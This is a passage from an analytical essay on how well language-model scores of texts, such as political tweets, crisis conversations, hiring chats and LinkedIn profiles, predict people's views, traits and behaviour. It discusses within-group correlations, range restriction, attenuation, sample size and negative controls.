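*Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2025), the later version of the study, includes 899 tweets posted after the end of GPT-4's training data. Members of the public had rated these tweets from left to right. Le Mens and Gallego compared language models with classifiers they had trained to predict the party of a tweet's author. The best classifier's scores correlated 0.78 with the public's ratings overall, but only 0.44 for Democrats' tweets and 0.56 for Republicans'. GPT-4's correlations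 were 0.90 overall, 0.69 for Democrats' tweets and 0.68 for Republicans'. As one would expect, training on party labels produced a score that separated the parties better than it ordered tweets within them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall correlation, 0.76, was almost the same as that classifier's, but its correlation was 0.68 for Republicans' tweets and 0.27 for Democrats'. A score can therefore work reasonably well in one group and badly in the other. These correlations are with human ratings of the same words, so they provide convergent evidence, not criterion evidence.

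*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found even larger differences between parties in Switzerland. Language-model agents standing in for individual lawmakers rated party press releases on proposed laws, and the researchers compared these ratings with ones based on the same lawmakers' speeches. The correlations were 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens and 0.43 for the Liberals, but only 0.25 for the centrist party Die Mitte and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Both sets of ratings came from models and texts, so even the highest correlation doesn't show that the agents can reproduce lawmakers' votes.

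### Older measures had the same weakness

The problem predates language models. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, examined six measures of candidates' ideology, based on questionnaires, votes in state legislatures, Twitter followers, campaign donors, voters' perceptions and experts' ratings. The measures typically placed over 95 per cent of candidates in the correct party, but within parties the average correlation between two measures was 0.57 for Democrats and 0.42 for Republicans.

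Tausanovitch and Warshaw also tested how well the measures predicted individual votes in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2012. Party membership alone predicted 91.7 per cent of votes. The donation-based score predicted 91.8 per cent, which sounds impressive until one compares the two figures. They suggest reporting the reduction in errors instead:

$$\text{improvement over party}=\frac{\text{errors using party}-\text{errors using the score}}{\text{errors using party}}.$$

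The donation score reduced errors by 1 per cent. The scores from Twitter followers and voters' perceptions, available for fewer members, reduced them by about 8 per cent. DW-NOMINATE, which is calculated from the votes themselves, reduced them by only 15 per cent, and a method designed to classify as many votes as possible on a single scale reduced them by 19 per cent. The last two figures show how much improvement was possible. A score that cuts errors by 8 per cent does roughly half as well as DW-NOMINATE.

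They offer two explanations for the weak correlations within parties. Each measure may reflect something specific to its source, such as what attracts donors or Twitter followers, or all of them may measure ideology with a lot of error. It is unclear from the data which is right. None of the six measures explained more than about a third of the variation in DW-NOMINATE scores among House Republicans. The tweet scores, with a correlation of 0.66, explain about 44 per cent among Republican senators. That looks like an improvement, but the two results come from different chambers and years.

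A correlation within parties can have the same flaw as a correlation across them, because parties contain groups of their own. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham 2023) gives the example of "y'all", a word more common in the American South, where voters tend to have more negative views of Joe Biden. A method that relies on word counts may treat "y'all" as a sign of hostility to Biden, although using the word expresses no opinion of him. If southern members of a party also vote more conservatively than their colleagues, the resulting score would also correlate with votes within the party. Burnham instead uses a language model to label the opinions that each text expresses and calculates ideology from those labels, which should reduce the problem.

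The day-trading forum might have separate boards for cryptocurrency and dividend shares. A score that picked up only each board's vocabulary could then correlate with day traders' accounts across the whole group. The researcher can check this by repeating the calculation within each board, although the samples will soon become small.

### Why correlations fall when a group has a narrow range

A score may track behaviour less closely within a group than across groups partly because the group's members are alike. Height predicts success in basketball much better among all adults than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. Tausanovitch and Warshaw note that as American parties became more extreme and more uniform, it became easier to predict votes from party and harder to predict differences within a party.

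If selection has narrowed the range of scores, and the relation between score and behaviour is otherwise the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the wider population and $u$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrower group divided by that in the wider population. Suppose the correlation among all private investors is 0.4, and pension savers' scores vary half as much as all investors' scores. The correlation among pension savers will be about 0.21, although a given difference in score goes with the same difference in holdings.

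In the extreme case, there is no variation within a group to predict. Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to score senators' support for gun control, and compared the scores with grades from the National Rifle Association. They point out that every Democratic senator had an F. The grades therefore cannot show whether the score tracks differences among Democrats.

The rated tweets show a milder effect. Among the tweets that GPT-4 scored, the ratings of two randomly chosen people correlated 0.54 overall, but only 0.22 for Democrats' tweets and 0.25 for Republicans'. People can easily tell a typical Democratic tweet from a typical Republican one, but they agree much less about which of two Democratic tweets is further left.

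Comparing slopes can help identify range restriction. If an extra point on the risk score goes with 4 percentage points more in volatile assets in both forums, the score is equally informative about holdings in each, even if the correlation is lower among the pension savers. Random error in the score complicates this comparison because it flattens the slope more in a group whose real differences are small.

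The researcher could use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation in a wider population, but should not use the combined forums as that population. That choice assumes that the relation within each forum also explains the gap between them, which is the point in doubt. The spread of scores in a broad sample of investors would be a better basis for the correction.

### Allowing for unreliable measures

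If the researcher knows how reliable both measures are, a formula gives the correlation to expect:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_xR_y},$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the score and the behaviour. If these are 0.7 and 0.5 among the day traders, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as $0.4\times\sqrt{0.35}$, or about 0.24. This is attenuation. For a within-group correlation, the reliabilities must come from within the group, since pooling the forums inflates them. The public's ratings of tweets, for instance, had a reliability of 0.92 overall but 0.80 for Democrats' tweets and 0.87 for Republicans'.

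The result also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. Running the model twice on the same posts might give 0.99, but this misses variation in the posts themselves, which may sound bolder one week than another for reasons unrelated to risk tolerance. A better method is to split each author's posts randomly into two halves, score each half separately and correlate the two scores across authors. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability of the score from all the posts is about $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.54 implies a reliability of about 0.70.

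Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_xR_y}$ estimates the true correlation. After allowing for error in the public's ratings, GPT-4's correlation rises from 0.69 to about 0.77 for Democrats' tweets and from 0.68 to 0.73 for Republicans' tweets. Error in the ratings therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between these within-party correlations and the overall correlation of 0.90.

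The correction doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it scales up the interval along with the estimate. With 150 day traders and an observed correlation of 0.24, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.08 to 0.39. With the reliabilities above, the corrected estimate is about 0.41 and its interval runs from 0.14 to 0.65, before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities. The corrected figure is relevant to whether the score reflects risk tolerance at all, but a broker who wants to use the score on customers should look at the uncorrected one, because the score will contain the same errors in use.

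### How many people a comparison needs

Weak correlations require large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of $r$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

people. That is 783 people for a correlation of 0.1, 194 for 0.2 and 85 for 0.3. These numbers apply to each group that the researcher wants to analyse separately, so detecting a correlation of 0.2 in both forums would take 194 day traders and 194 pension savers.

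In this formula, $r$ is the correlation the researcher expects to observe after attenuation. A researcher who expects a true correlation of 0.4 and ignores unreliability would recruit 47 day traders, but if attenuation lowers the observed correlation to 0.24, the study needs about 134. Improving the measure of behaviour, for example by adding weeks of account records, may be cheaper than recruiting the extra people.

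Testing whether the correlation differs between the two forums takes even more people. To detect a difference between a correlation of 0.3 among day traders and 0.1 among pension savers, the researcher would need about 360 authors in each forum. Many studies that find a significant correlation in one group but not in the other cannot show that the correlations differ.

The sample size is the number of authors, not the number of posts. Collecting 20 posts from each of 50 authors makes each author's score more reliable, but there are still only 50 accounts to compare with the scores.

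### Regression with group as a control

A regression can do the within-group comparison in one step and allow for other differences between authors:

$$B_i=\beta_0+\beta_1S_i+\beta_2G_i+\beta_3S_iG_i+\epsilon_i.$$

$B_i$ is the share of author $i$'s account in volatile assets, $S_i$ is the risk score, and $G_i$ is again 1 for a day trader and 0 for a pension saver. The slope is $\beta_1$ among pension savers and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ among day traders. In the invented case where $r_w$ is zero, a regression without $G_i$ would give a clearly positive slope for the score, but one with $G_i$ would give a slope of zero in both forums.

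In *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress*, Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026) scored speeches for how far they relied on evidence rather than intuition. They calculated the score by averaging ratings from three language models with a measure based on embeddings. They then compared each member's average score in each two-year Congress from 1973 to 2024 with the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score, which reflects how many bills a member introduces, how far they progress and how important they are.

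The overall correlation was 0.141, so the speech score explained about 2 per cent of the variation in effectiveness. In a regression that controlled for party, seniority, committee posts and other established predictors, the coefficient on the speech score was 0.163. It fell to 0.129 when Aroyehun and colleagues also controlled for speech topics and how much each member spoke.

Party is very unlikely to have produced this correlation, because Republicans and Democrats with otherwise similar characteristics did not differ significantly in effectiveness. The between-party part of the formula is therefore close to zero. Members' roles are a more serious concern, because committee chairs used more evidence-based language than other members and presumably find it easier to advance bills. The coefficient remained positive when the regression controlled for those roles, which makes the result more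 convincing but doesn't show that citing evidence helps bills pass.

The forum researcher could add age, income and wealth in the same way. A variable that risk tolerance affects is a poor choice, because controlling for it would remove part of the relation the researcher is trying to measure. For example, bold investors may be more likely to ask their broker for permission to trade options, and that permission leads to more volatile accounts.

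This regression, like the one on nuisance features, can adjust only for what the researcher has measured. Among the day traders, the score could still correlate with the accounts because traders who are more interested in markets use more trading slang and buy more single stocks.

### Outcomes the construct should not predict

Researchers can look for such a rival explanation with a negative control, an outcome that the rival explanation predicts and the construct does not. For instance, economists studying a new law may check whether its supposed effect appears before the law comes into force. If it does, something other than the law is probably responsible.

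For the forums, the outcome could be how many of the broker's market newsletters an author opens, which should depend mostly on interest in markets. The last digit of the account number would be useless, because neither risk tolerance nor interest in markets could predict it, so every score would pass.

Few outcomes are completely unrelated to a construct. Risk-tolerant people may well read slightly more about markets, so a small correlation with opening newsletters would not count against the score. The score is in doubt if it predicts newsletter reading as well as it predicts volatile holdings. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns this comparison into a formal test for outcomes with two values, such as high or low.

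For the day traders, the test would work as follows:

1. Using some of the authors, convert the risk score into a probability of high volatile holdings, and separately into a probability of high newsletter reading.
2. For each remaining author, calculate the size of the error in each prediction. One measure is the log loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what actually happened.
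3. Subtract the error for holdings from the error for newsletters, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero.

The test starts by assuming that the score predicts the unintended outcome at least as well as the intended one. If the data are clearly inconsistent with that assumption, the score passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the assumption may be true or the sample may be too small to rule it out.

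The main demonstration used a model trained to predict which law students would get above-median first-year grades. The model passed the test for gender but not for race. For 91 per cent of the students, it predicted race with less error than it predicted first-year grades, final grades or whether they passed the bar exam. The AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. A second version of the model, designed to hide information about race, also failed.

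The test is less reliable when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the law school data, 93 per cent of students were white. After the first step, a score with no information would give every student a 93 per cent chance of being white, with an average log loss of about 0.25. It would give every student a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69, so it would seem to predict race better than grades. The AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, so the concern about race in this example still looks justified, but the failed test adds little evidence for it.

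The same weakness may have affected the other demonstration, on COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25, although the AUC was slightly higher for re-arrest (0.70 against 0.69). Far fewer than half of the defendants were under 25, which makes age easier to predict when measured by log loss. COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The threshold was stricter than the usual 0.05 because the analysis tested two unintended outcomes.

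The forum researcher can avoid the problem by splitting both outcomes at their medians within each forum, so that half the authors are high on each. The researcher can also keep the original numbers and compare the score's correlation with holdings to its correlation with newsletters. Resampling the authors many times with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the correlations each time, gives an interval for that difference.

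Either comparison can mislead if one outcome is measured more reliably than the other. Suppose the score has the same true correlation with both outcomes, but newsletter reading has a reliability of 0.9 and volatile holdings only 0.5. The observed correlation will be about a third higher for newsletter reading than for volatile holdings. The researcher should collect more weeks of account records before concluding that the score measures interest in markets.

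## What comparisons with behaviour have found for scores of people

Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, turned what adults wrote about their mental health into a score for how much support they needed. The score correlated 0.77 with a depression questionnaire but only 0.16 with how often the same people had visited health services for their mental health. The record of visits, rather than a failure of the score, may account for much of the drop. Other recent results are also hard to interpret, because the measures researchers call "behaviour", "outcome" or "ground truth" are often closer to a questionnaire than to the forum authors' account records.

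### Need for mental health support

Wiebel and colleagues recruited people online in Britain and the United States, about half of whom reported a diagnosis of depression or an anxiety disorder. Participants described their mental health over the past two weeks, any suicidal thoughts and their medical history, and chose words to describe how depressed they had felt. Most finished in about five minutes.

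Wiebel and colleagues used a language model to convert people's written answers into embeddings, and trained a regression to combine these into a score from 1 (no support needed) to 5 (potential crisis). The training data came from 600 people whose answers psychology students had rated on the same scale. The researchers registered the model and their predictions before testing it on 212 other participants. Two or three psychotherapists had rated each of these participants after seeing all the data from a ten-week study, including questionnaires and a clinical interview.

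The table shows the correlations for the full score and for a simpler version based only on the first answer.

| Compared with | Full score | First answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapists' average rating | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Depression questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Stress questionnaire | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Anxiety questionnaire | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Suicidality questionnaire | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Life satisfaction questionnaire | −0.66 | −0.63 |
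| Harmony in life questionnaire | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Health-care visits | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Sick days | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The score's agreement with the psychotherapists is impressive, but only about as close as the agreement between two of them. Wiebel and colleagues point out that the score's correlation of 0.82 with the psychotherapists' average rating is higher than the correlation of 0.78 between two of the psychotherapists. But an average of several ratings is more reliable than a single one, and the score correlated 0.77 and 0.73 with those two psychotherapists individually. The psychotherapists had also read the answers that the model scored and seen the questionnaire results, so these correlations are not independent pieces of evidence.

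All the correlations pool people with and without a diagnosis. Pooling probably has little effect on the agreement with psychotherapists. If the two groups differed by one standard deviation on both the score and the ratings, that difference alone would produce a correlation of 0.20, and the within-group correlation would still be about 0.78.

Most of the 0.16 correlation between the score and visits could come from the difference between people with and without a diagnosis. People with a diagnosis have usually seen a professional, and many may still be in treatment. If they differed from the others by one standard deviation on the score and half a standard deviation on visits, those gaps alone would produce a correlation of 0.11, leaving a within-group correlation of only about 0.06. The sizes of these gaps are guesses.

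Participants recalled their visits and sick days from the past three months and decided for themselves which were due to their mental health, so neither measure came from an independent record. The text also overlaps with the visits, because some people mentioned psychiatric medication in their medical history, and such answers were associated with higher scores. The simpler version, which leaves out the medical history, had a slightly lower correlation with visits that was not statistically significant.

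The sample was also too small to detect weak relations reliably. The 95 per cent intervals run from about 0.03 to 0.29 for visits and from −0.05 to 0.22 for sick days. Wiebel and colleagues had predicted correlations of at least 0.10, but a sample of 212 people has only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10.

They suggest that sick days varied too little to be a good test, since 90 per cent of the 212 participants reported none. With so few people taking sick leave, the correlation between normally distributed scores and having taken any could not exceed about 0.6, even if the people who took it were exactly those with the highest scores. That is still far above the observed 0.09, so the lack of variation cannot fully explain the weak correlation.

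A more basic problem is that needing support is different from getting it. Wiebel and colleagues want the score to help people who do not realise they need help, and they cite an estimate that only 23 per cent of people with mental health problems in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment. A perfect measure of need would therefore give high scores to many people who had made no visits. A low correlation with visits counts against using the score to predict demand for clinics, but it is only weak evidence that the score does not measure need.

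The main article does not report how well the questionnaires and the psychotherapists' ratings predicted the same visits. If the depression questionnaire also correlated about 0.16 with visits, the text score predicted them just as well. That is quite possible, because people's answers usually correlate only weakly with their behaviour.

In a more encouraging exploratory result, the score predicted depression, anxiety, stress and suicidality ten weeks later, even after adjusting for each person's earlier result on the same questionnaire. The written answers therefore seem to contain information that the questionnaires missed, although the later outcomes were also measured by questionnaire.

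### Emergency interventions on a crisis line

Crisis Text Line is a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. When a counsellor judges that someone is at high risk of suicide, a supervisor decides whether to contact the emergency services. In the second of the two studies in *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) tried to predict that decision from the conversation. The charity had recorded the outcome, so they did not have to rely on anyone's memory.

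They scored each conversation for 49 suicide risk factors, such as hopelessness and talk of lethal means. For each factor, they compared the embeddings of typical phrases, which clinicians had checked, with the embedding of every clause in the conversation, and used the highest similarity as the score. They then trained a model that combines many decision trees on 3,500 conversations to weigh these scores, along with counts of words and messages.

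Low and colleagues tested the program on 2,358 other conversations, of which 206, or 9 per cent, had ended in an emergency intervention. They measured its success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that ended in an intervention, and recall is the share of conversations ending in an intervention that the program flagged. Random guessing would give an area of about 0.09, and perfect prediction would give 1. The program's area was about 0.52 after the first 28 messages and 0.62 for whole conversations.

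The paper is inconsistent about the base rate, so it is unclear how far 0.62 is above chance. The number of cases implies a base rate of 9 per cent, which would make 0.62 about seven times the chance level. The graph of the results uses 22 per cent, which would make it 2.8 times. Either way, the program predicted the decision much better than chance, and a warning early in a conversation could be useful to supervisors.

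The result is weaker evidence that the scores measure suicide risk, partly because of how Low and colleagues chose the groups. Everyone in both groups had suicidal thoughts, but people in the intervention group also had a plan, access to means and a timeframe, while people in the comparison group had none of these. Leaving out everyone in between made the groups easier to separate. Talk of lethal means was the best predictor and contributed about 28 times as much as hopelessness, but access to means was one of the criteria that defined the groups.

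The supervisor's decision was also based largely on what the person had written. Predicting it is therefore similar to predicting a human reader's judgement of the same text, although this judgement had serious consequences. The test is prospective in that the program was given the start of a conversation and the decision came near the end. Hospital records from the following days would be a more independent test of risk.

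Some of the predictors may reflect the counsellor's behaviour. The ratio of the person's words to the counsellor's was the third most useful predictor, and the number of messages the counsellor sent was the fifth. A counsellor who is already worried probably writes differently, much as interviewers ask depressed people different questions. The fourth most useful predictor was talk of police and prison, which could include discussion of sending help.

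Low and colleagues compared two groups but did not examine differences within either, so their study cannot show whether the scores rank people within the high-risk group by risk. They present the study as an illustration of methods rather than a full validation.

In the first study by Low and colleagues, a score separated groups while missing much of its construct. The scorer compared each crisis conversation with a single typical phrase for a problem, such as an eating disorder or bullying. It separated conversations about that problem from others with an average AUC of 0.82, but when tested on other obvious phrases for the same problem, it detected only 51 per cent of them. A scorer with many phrases had the same average AUC and detected all the test phrases, as expected, since they were already on its list.

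### Personality scores in hiring

In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) studied 45 candidates for two jobs at a bank and 114 other professionals in Serbia and Montenegro. Everyone completed a personality questionnaire and then answered at least 15 open questions from a chatbot built on GPT-4. The chatbot scored the answers for the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

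The chatbot's scores, for candidates and other professionals combined, correlated with the questionnaire's at 0.45 for conscientiousness, 0.44 for extraversion, 0.36 for openness and 0.26 for agreeableness. The correlation for neuroticism was 0.09 in the results table and −0.10 in the text, but neither was significant. The chatbot's agreeableness score correlated more with the questionnaire's extraversion score (0.34) than with its agreeableness score, so it may not measure agreeableness at all.

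The study's best-known finding in the chatbot's favour concerns social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Dukanovic and Krpan matched 33 candidates with 33 other professionals on age, gender, education and job level. The candidates scored about 4.6 points higher on a 13-item scale of this bias. On the personality questionnaire, they described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable. The chatbot's scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

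Dukanovic and Krpan conclude that the chatbot's scores are less open to this bias. They may be right, since it is harder to work out what an open question is testing. But a score with a lot of random error would also show no significant difference, especially with only 66 people. The chatbot's neuroticism score, for example, was unrelated to the questionnaire's, so its stability between the groups is not a reason to trust it.

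The other finding, that the chatbot had "lower predictive validity", needs even more caution. The outcomes were education level and whether the person held a management or executive job. Participants reported both themselves, and both predated their conversation with the chatbot. Nobody measured how well participants later did their jobs, so the study provides little evidence about whether a bank should use the chatbot to choose employees.

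The chatbot's scores predicted neither education nor job level after Dukanovic and Krpan controlled for age, gender and whether the person was a candidate. These controls make the analysis closer to a within-group comparison than the pooled correlations are. The questionnaire did only slightly better. Its conscientiousness score predicted having a higher degree rather than only a school education, but none of its trait scores significantly predicted job level.

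These comparisons involve small numbers of people. Only 17 of the 159 participants had no education beyond high school. All 38 managers and executives were in the non-candidate group, so the 45 candidates contributed almost nothing to the analysis of job level. A significant result for the questionnaire and a non-significant one for the chatbot also do not show that the two differ. The evidence that the chatbot has lower predictive validity therefore comes mainly from one trait and one outcome.

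Dukanovic and Krpan also describe a more favourable result from a 2023 study by Fan and colleagues, in which a chatbot interviewed undergraduates. The chatbot's personality scores improved on a questionnaire's predictions of students' grades and of how well their peers thought they had adjusted to college. The scores themselves were only weakly related to these outcomes. Still, grades are a more independent outcome than a job title self-reported on a survey, so this is better evidence that a chatbot's score can add to what a questionnaire predicts.

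### LinkedIn profiles and diaries

LinkedIn profiles appeal to recruiters because applicants have already written them. In *In the Blink of an AI*, Härtel gave 406 profiles to Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, and asked it to judge each person's intelligence, Big Five traits and narcissism. Across all profiles, its judgements correlated 0.24 with tested intelligence and 0.20 with test scores for both openness and extraversion. Its judgements of less visible traits were no better than chance.

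An intelligence test records what someone can do, which makes it more independent than a questionnaire, but it doesn't record how they perform at work. A correlation of 0.24 means Copilot's judgements accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. Some of that may come from degrees and job titles, which a recruiter can see without Copilot.

Härtel had Copilot judge every profile twice. The two sets correlated up to 0.81 for observable traits, but as low as 0.31 for others. A score with a reliability of 0.31 could not correlate above about 0.56 with a perfect measure of the trait, even if random error were its only fault. Copilot also gave overly positive judgements within a narrow range, failed to distinguish some traits from one another, and treated demographic groups differently. Härtel concludes that using it to select applicants could be harmful. Newer models would probably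 be more consistent, but they cannot recover information missing from a profile.

Longer and more personal text seems to work better. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude scored people's Big Five traits from their streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by other people typically do. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* found that models could also measure psychiatric symptoms from undirected language. It suggests that short texts might replace dozens of self-report questions if further validation supports the ratings.

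These models had no special training for the task. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that such models agreed least with self-reports, and that agreement improved as researchers customised the scorer. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the texts and models differed, but they suggest that a good result with one scorer may not apply to another.

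*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan article about the stream-of-thought and diary study, reports that the models predicted "key behaviors" and daily emotions as well as or better than the people closest to the participants did. This could be an important success, but how much it adds depends on whether the behaviours came from outside records or from the participants' own reports.

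*Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* calls for comparisons with observable behaviour as well as self-reports. Assessment centres, where employers watch applicants complete tasks, are one possible source of such behaviour. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) applied language models to recordings of 363 people in online group discussions. The models scored the observed behaviour itself, so an independent check would need another record.

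Text sometimes does better than rating scales on an outside criterion. Low and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at actors' expressions of emotions such as happiness, sadness and contempt. Some described each expression in words, while others rated it on a scale. A model identified the intended emotion more accurately from the words than from the ratings.

In another experiment, people wrote about states such as depression or anxiety, and readers then summarised each account in five words and completed symptom questionnaires about it. Again, models identified the original state better from the words than from the questionnaires. In both experiments, though, the right answer was a category. The results show that words can be very good for distinguishing one emotion from another, which fits known-groups evidence better than it fits a claim to rank anxious people by severity.

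### A model trained to predict individuals

The largest recent test is *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026). Ye, Huo and colleagues introduce Chiron, a language model trained to score 109 psychological constructs and to predict people's answers and choices. They compared it with the Qwen model they built it from and with three leading general-purpose models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

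Chiron derives its scores directly from the list of numbers that represents a person's text inside the model, rather than generating them as words. Ye and colleagues compared these scores with self-reports in five collections of essays and online posts, covering nine constructs such as anxiety, depression and the Big Five. Correlations across people within each collection averaged 0.39 for Chiron and 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models.

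This is a modest improvement, from about 12 per cent of the variation in self-reports for the best of the other models to about 15 per cent. It also suggests that more capable general-purpose models are still limited in how well they can infer a person's questionnaire answers from their writing. The frontier models were among the strongest available, but their average correlations are similar to those that Dukanovic and Krpan found with GPT-4. The texts and constructs are too different for a direct comparison, however.

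Ye and colleagues also criticise the frontier models for giving scores that are too close together. On one collection of Reddit posts, those scores varied only about 40 per cent as much as self-reports, compared with 57 per cent for Chiron's. But a narrow range can be appropriate when a text contains little information about its author. If a score correlates 0.4 with self-reports, the predictions with the smallest average squared error would vary 40 per cent as much as the self-reports.

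The correlations among Chiron's scores for different constructs closely matched those in published research, with correlations of about 0.81 between the two sets of figures. Cronbach and Meehl would expect a valid set of measures to show this pattern, but the result is less convincing than it first appears. Language models train on a great deal of text about which traits go together, and Chiron was also trained on questionnaires, so it could reproduce the usual relation between anxiety and depression while often being wrong about who is anxious.

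To test how well models predict individual behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave each model part of a person's record and asked it to predict the rest. Across 29 domains, Chiron was right 50.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 per cent for the frontier models. It came first in 28 of them.

In 23 of those domains, however, the "behaviour" was an answer that the researchers had withheld from a survey or questionnaire. In one, a model sees someone's views on family and work and predicts how justifiable they consider cheating on taxes, not whether they cheat. Five other domains used labels attached to people's writing, such as a mental-health condition. In the last, a language model extracted habits and preferences from personal blogs, and the researchers turned some of them into multiple-choice questions. None of these sources records behaviour directly, as a broker's record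 of purchases does.

The comparison also favours Chiron because it had trained on other people's answers in 25 of the domains. In those domains, its average accuracy was 52.2 per cent, almost 10 percentage points above the best other model. In the four domains that Ye and colleagues left out of the prediction training, it led the best other model by about 2 points (39.1 against 37.0 per cent). Three of these four questionnaires are also among the sources for training Chiron's construct scores, so they may not have been entirely new to it.

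Chiron did much better at predicting differences between group averages. For 25 such effects from social science experiments outside its training data, its estimates correlated 0.87 with the published effect sizes. This is little evidence of how well Chiron can tell apart participants in the same condition. Ye and colleagues say Chiron is for research only and should not be used for high-stakes decisions about hiring, credit, insurance or diagnosis.

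### Questionnaire and behavioural results compared

Only Wiebel and colleagues report correlations with both questionnaires and reported behaviour for the same people, so theirs is the only study in the table where the size of the difference is clear. In the other studies, the measures are on different scales or one side of the comparison is missing.

| Study | Result with questionnaires or tests | Result with behaviour or nearest substitute | Behavioural result compared with questionnaire result | Across or within groups |
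|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiebel and colleagues: need for support | 0.62 to 0.77 with symptom questionnaires | 0.16 with visits, 0.09 with sick days, both self-reported | Weaker by 0.46 to 0.68 | Across people with and without a diagnosis |
| Low and colleagues: crisis conversations | No questionnaire | Precision-recall area of 0.62, with chance at 0.09 or 0.22 | No comparison possible | Across two contrasting groups |
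| Dukanovic and Krpan: hiring chatbot | 0.26 to 0.45 for four traits, about zero for neuroticism | No significant relation with education or job level | Apparently weaker, by an unknown amount | Questionnaire results pooled; outcomes adjusted for candidate status |
| Härtel: LinkedIn profiles | 0.24 for intelligence, 0.20 for openness and extraversion | Test scores only | No comparison possible | Across all profiles |
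| Ye and colleagues: Chiron | Average of 0.39 with self-reports | 50.4% accuracy, mostly on withheld survey answers | Not on the same scale | Across people within each collection or domain |

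## Allowing for the difference between what people write and what they think or do

Even a perfectly accurate rating of a text may reveal little about its author. A day trader who posts that only cowards sell in a crash may have sold everything that morning. If a model rates the post as bold, the rating is correct and will probably be the same on every run, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how the trader feels about risk or handles money.

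### Writing for an audience

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a performance in which people choose different "fronts" for different audiences. *Value Faces* (2026) cites this idea alongside Walther's argument that people tailor their online writing even more deliberately than their speech, because they can edit it before anyone sees it.

In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) asked 390 American social media users how their posts compare with their private opinions. On average, users agreed that the two differ and that they feel pressure to conform. Twenty-nine per cent said they amplify their opinions. Users were more likely to stay silent on a topic if they had a large audience or thought few of their contacts agreed with them. Among users willing to post, those who expected less support reported larger differences between their private and public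 opinions.

Some people understated their views when they posted, and others overstated them. One person posted milder opinions about Gaza than they held, for fear of being called antisemitic. Another posted strong support for Black Lives Matter because his friends expected it, although he had no strong views. These are all self-reports, and the survey left out cases where someone posts the opposite of what they believe.

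People also sometimes express a different emotion from the one they felt. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from the people who wrote them, who labelled both what they had felt during the event behind the post and what they had expressed in it. The main emotion differed in about 10 per cent of posts. On those posts, F1 fell by 0.21 for the researchers' model and by 0.25 for human readers.

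Human readers are therefore a poor guide to what a model has missed. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' labels for 729 posts with the writers' own labels, using 27 emotions and "neutral". Language models from 2024 had an average F1 of 0.40. Human readers scored 0.32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they differed on at least two of these. Newer models may do better, but they can't recover a feeling that the writer left out.

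Genre conventions, like an audience, can make what people write differ from what they think. American companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports, so a long list of risks doesn't show that the managers are worried. Boasting may also be a convention on a day-trading forum.

Suppose a model reads the forum posts perfectly, and boldness in a post differs from the author's risk tolerance only because of the audience. The score for author $i$ in forum $g$ is then

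$$S_i = C_i + m_g + u_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the author's risk tolerance, $m_g$ is the usual exaggeration or restraint in that forum, and $u_i$ is how far the author departs from what is usual there. If every day trader exaggerates by the same amount, only the forum's average changes. Differences in $u_i$ weaken the within-group correlation with the accounts. If $u_i$ varies as much as risk tolerance and is unrelated to it, the score cannot correlate above 0.71 with risk tolerance within the forum.

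### Who writes, and when

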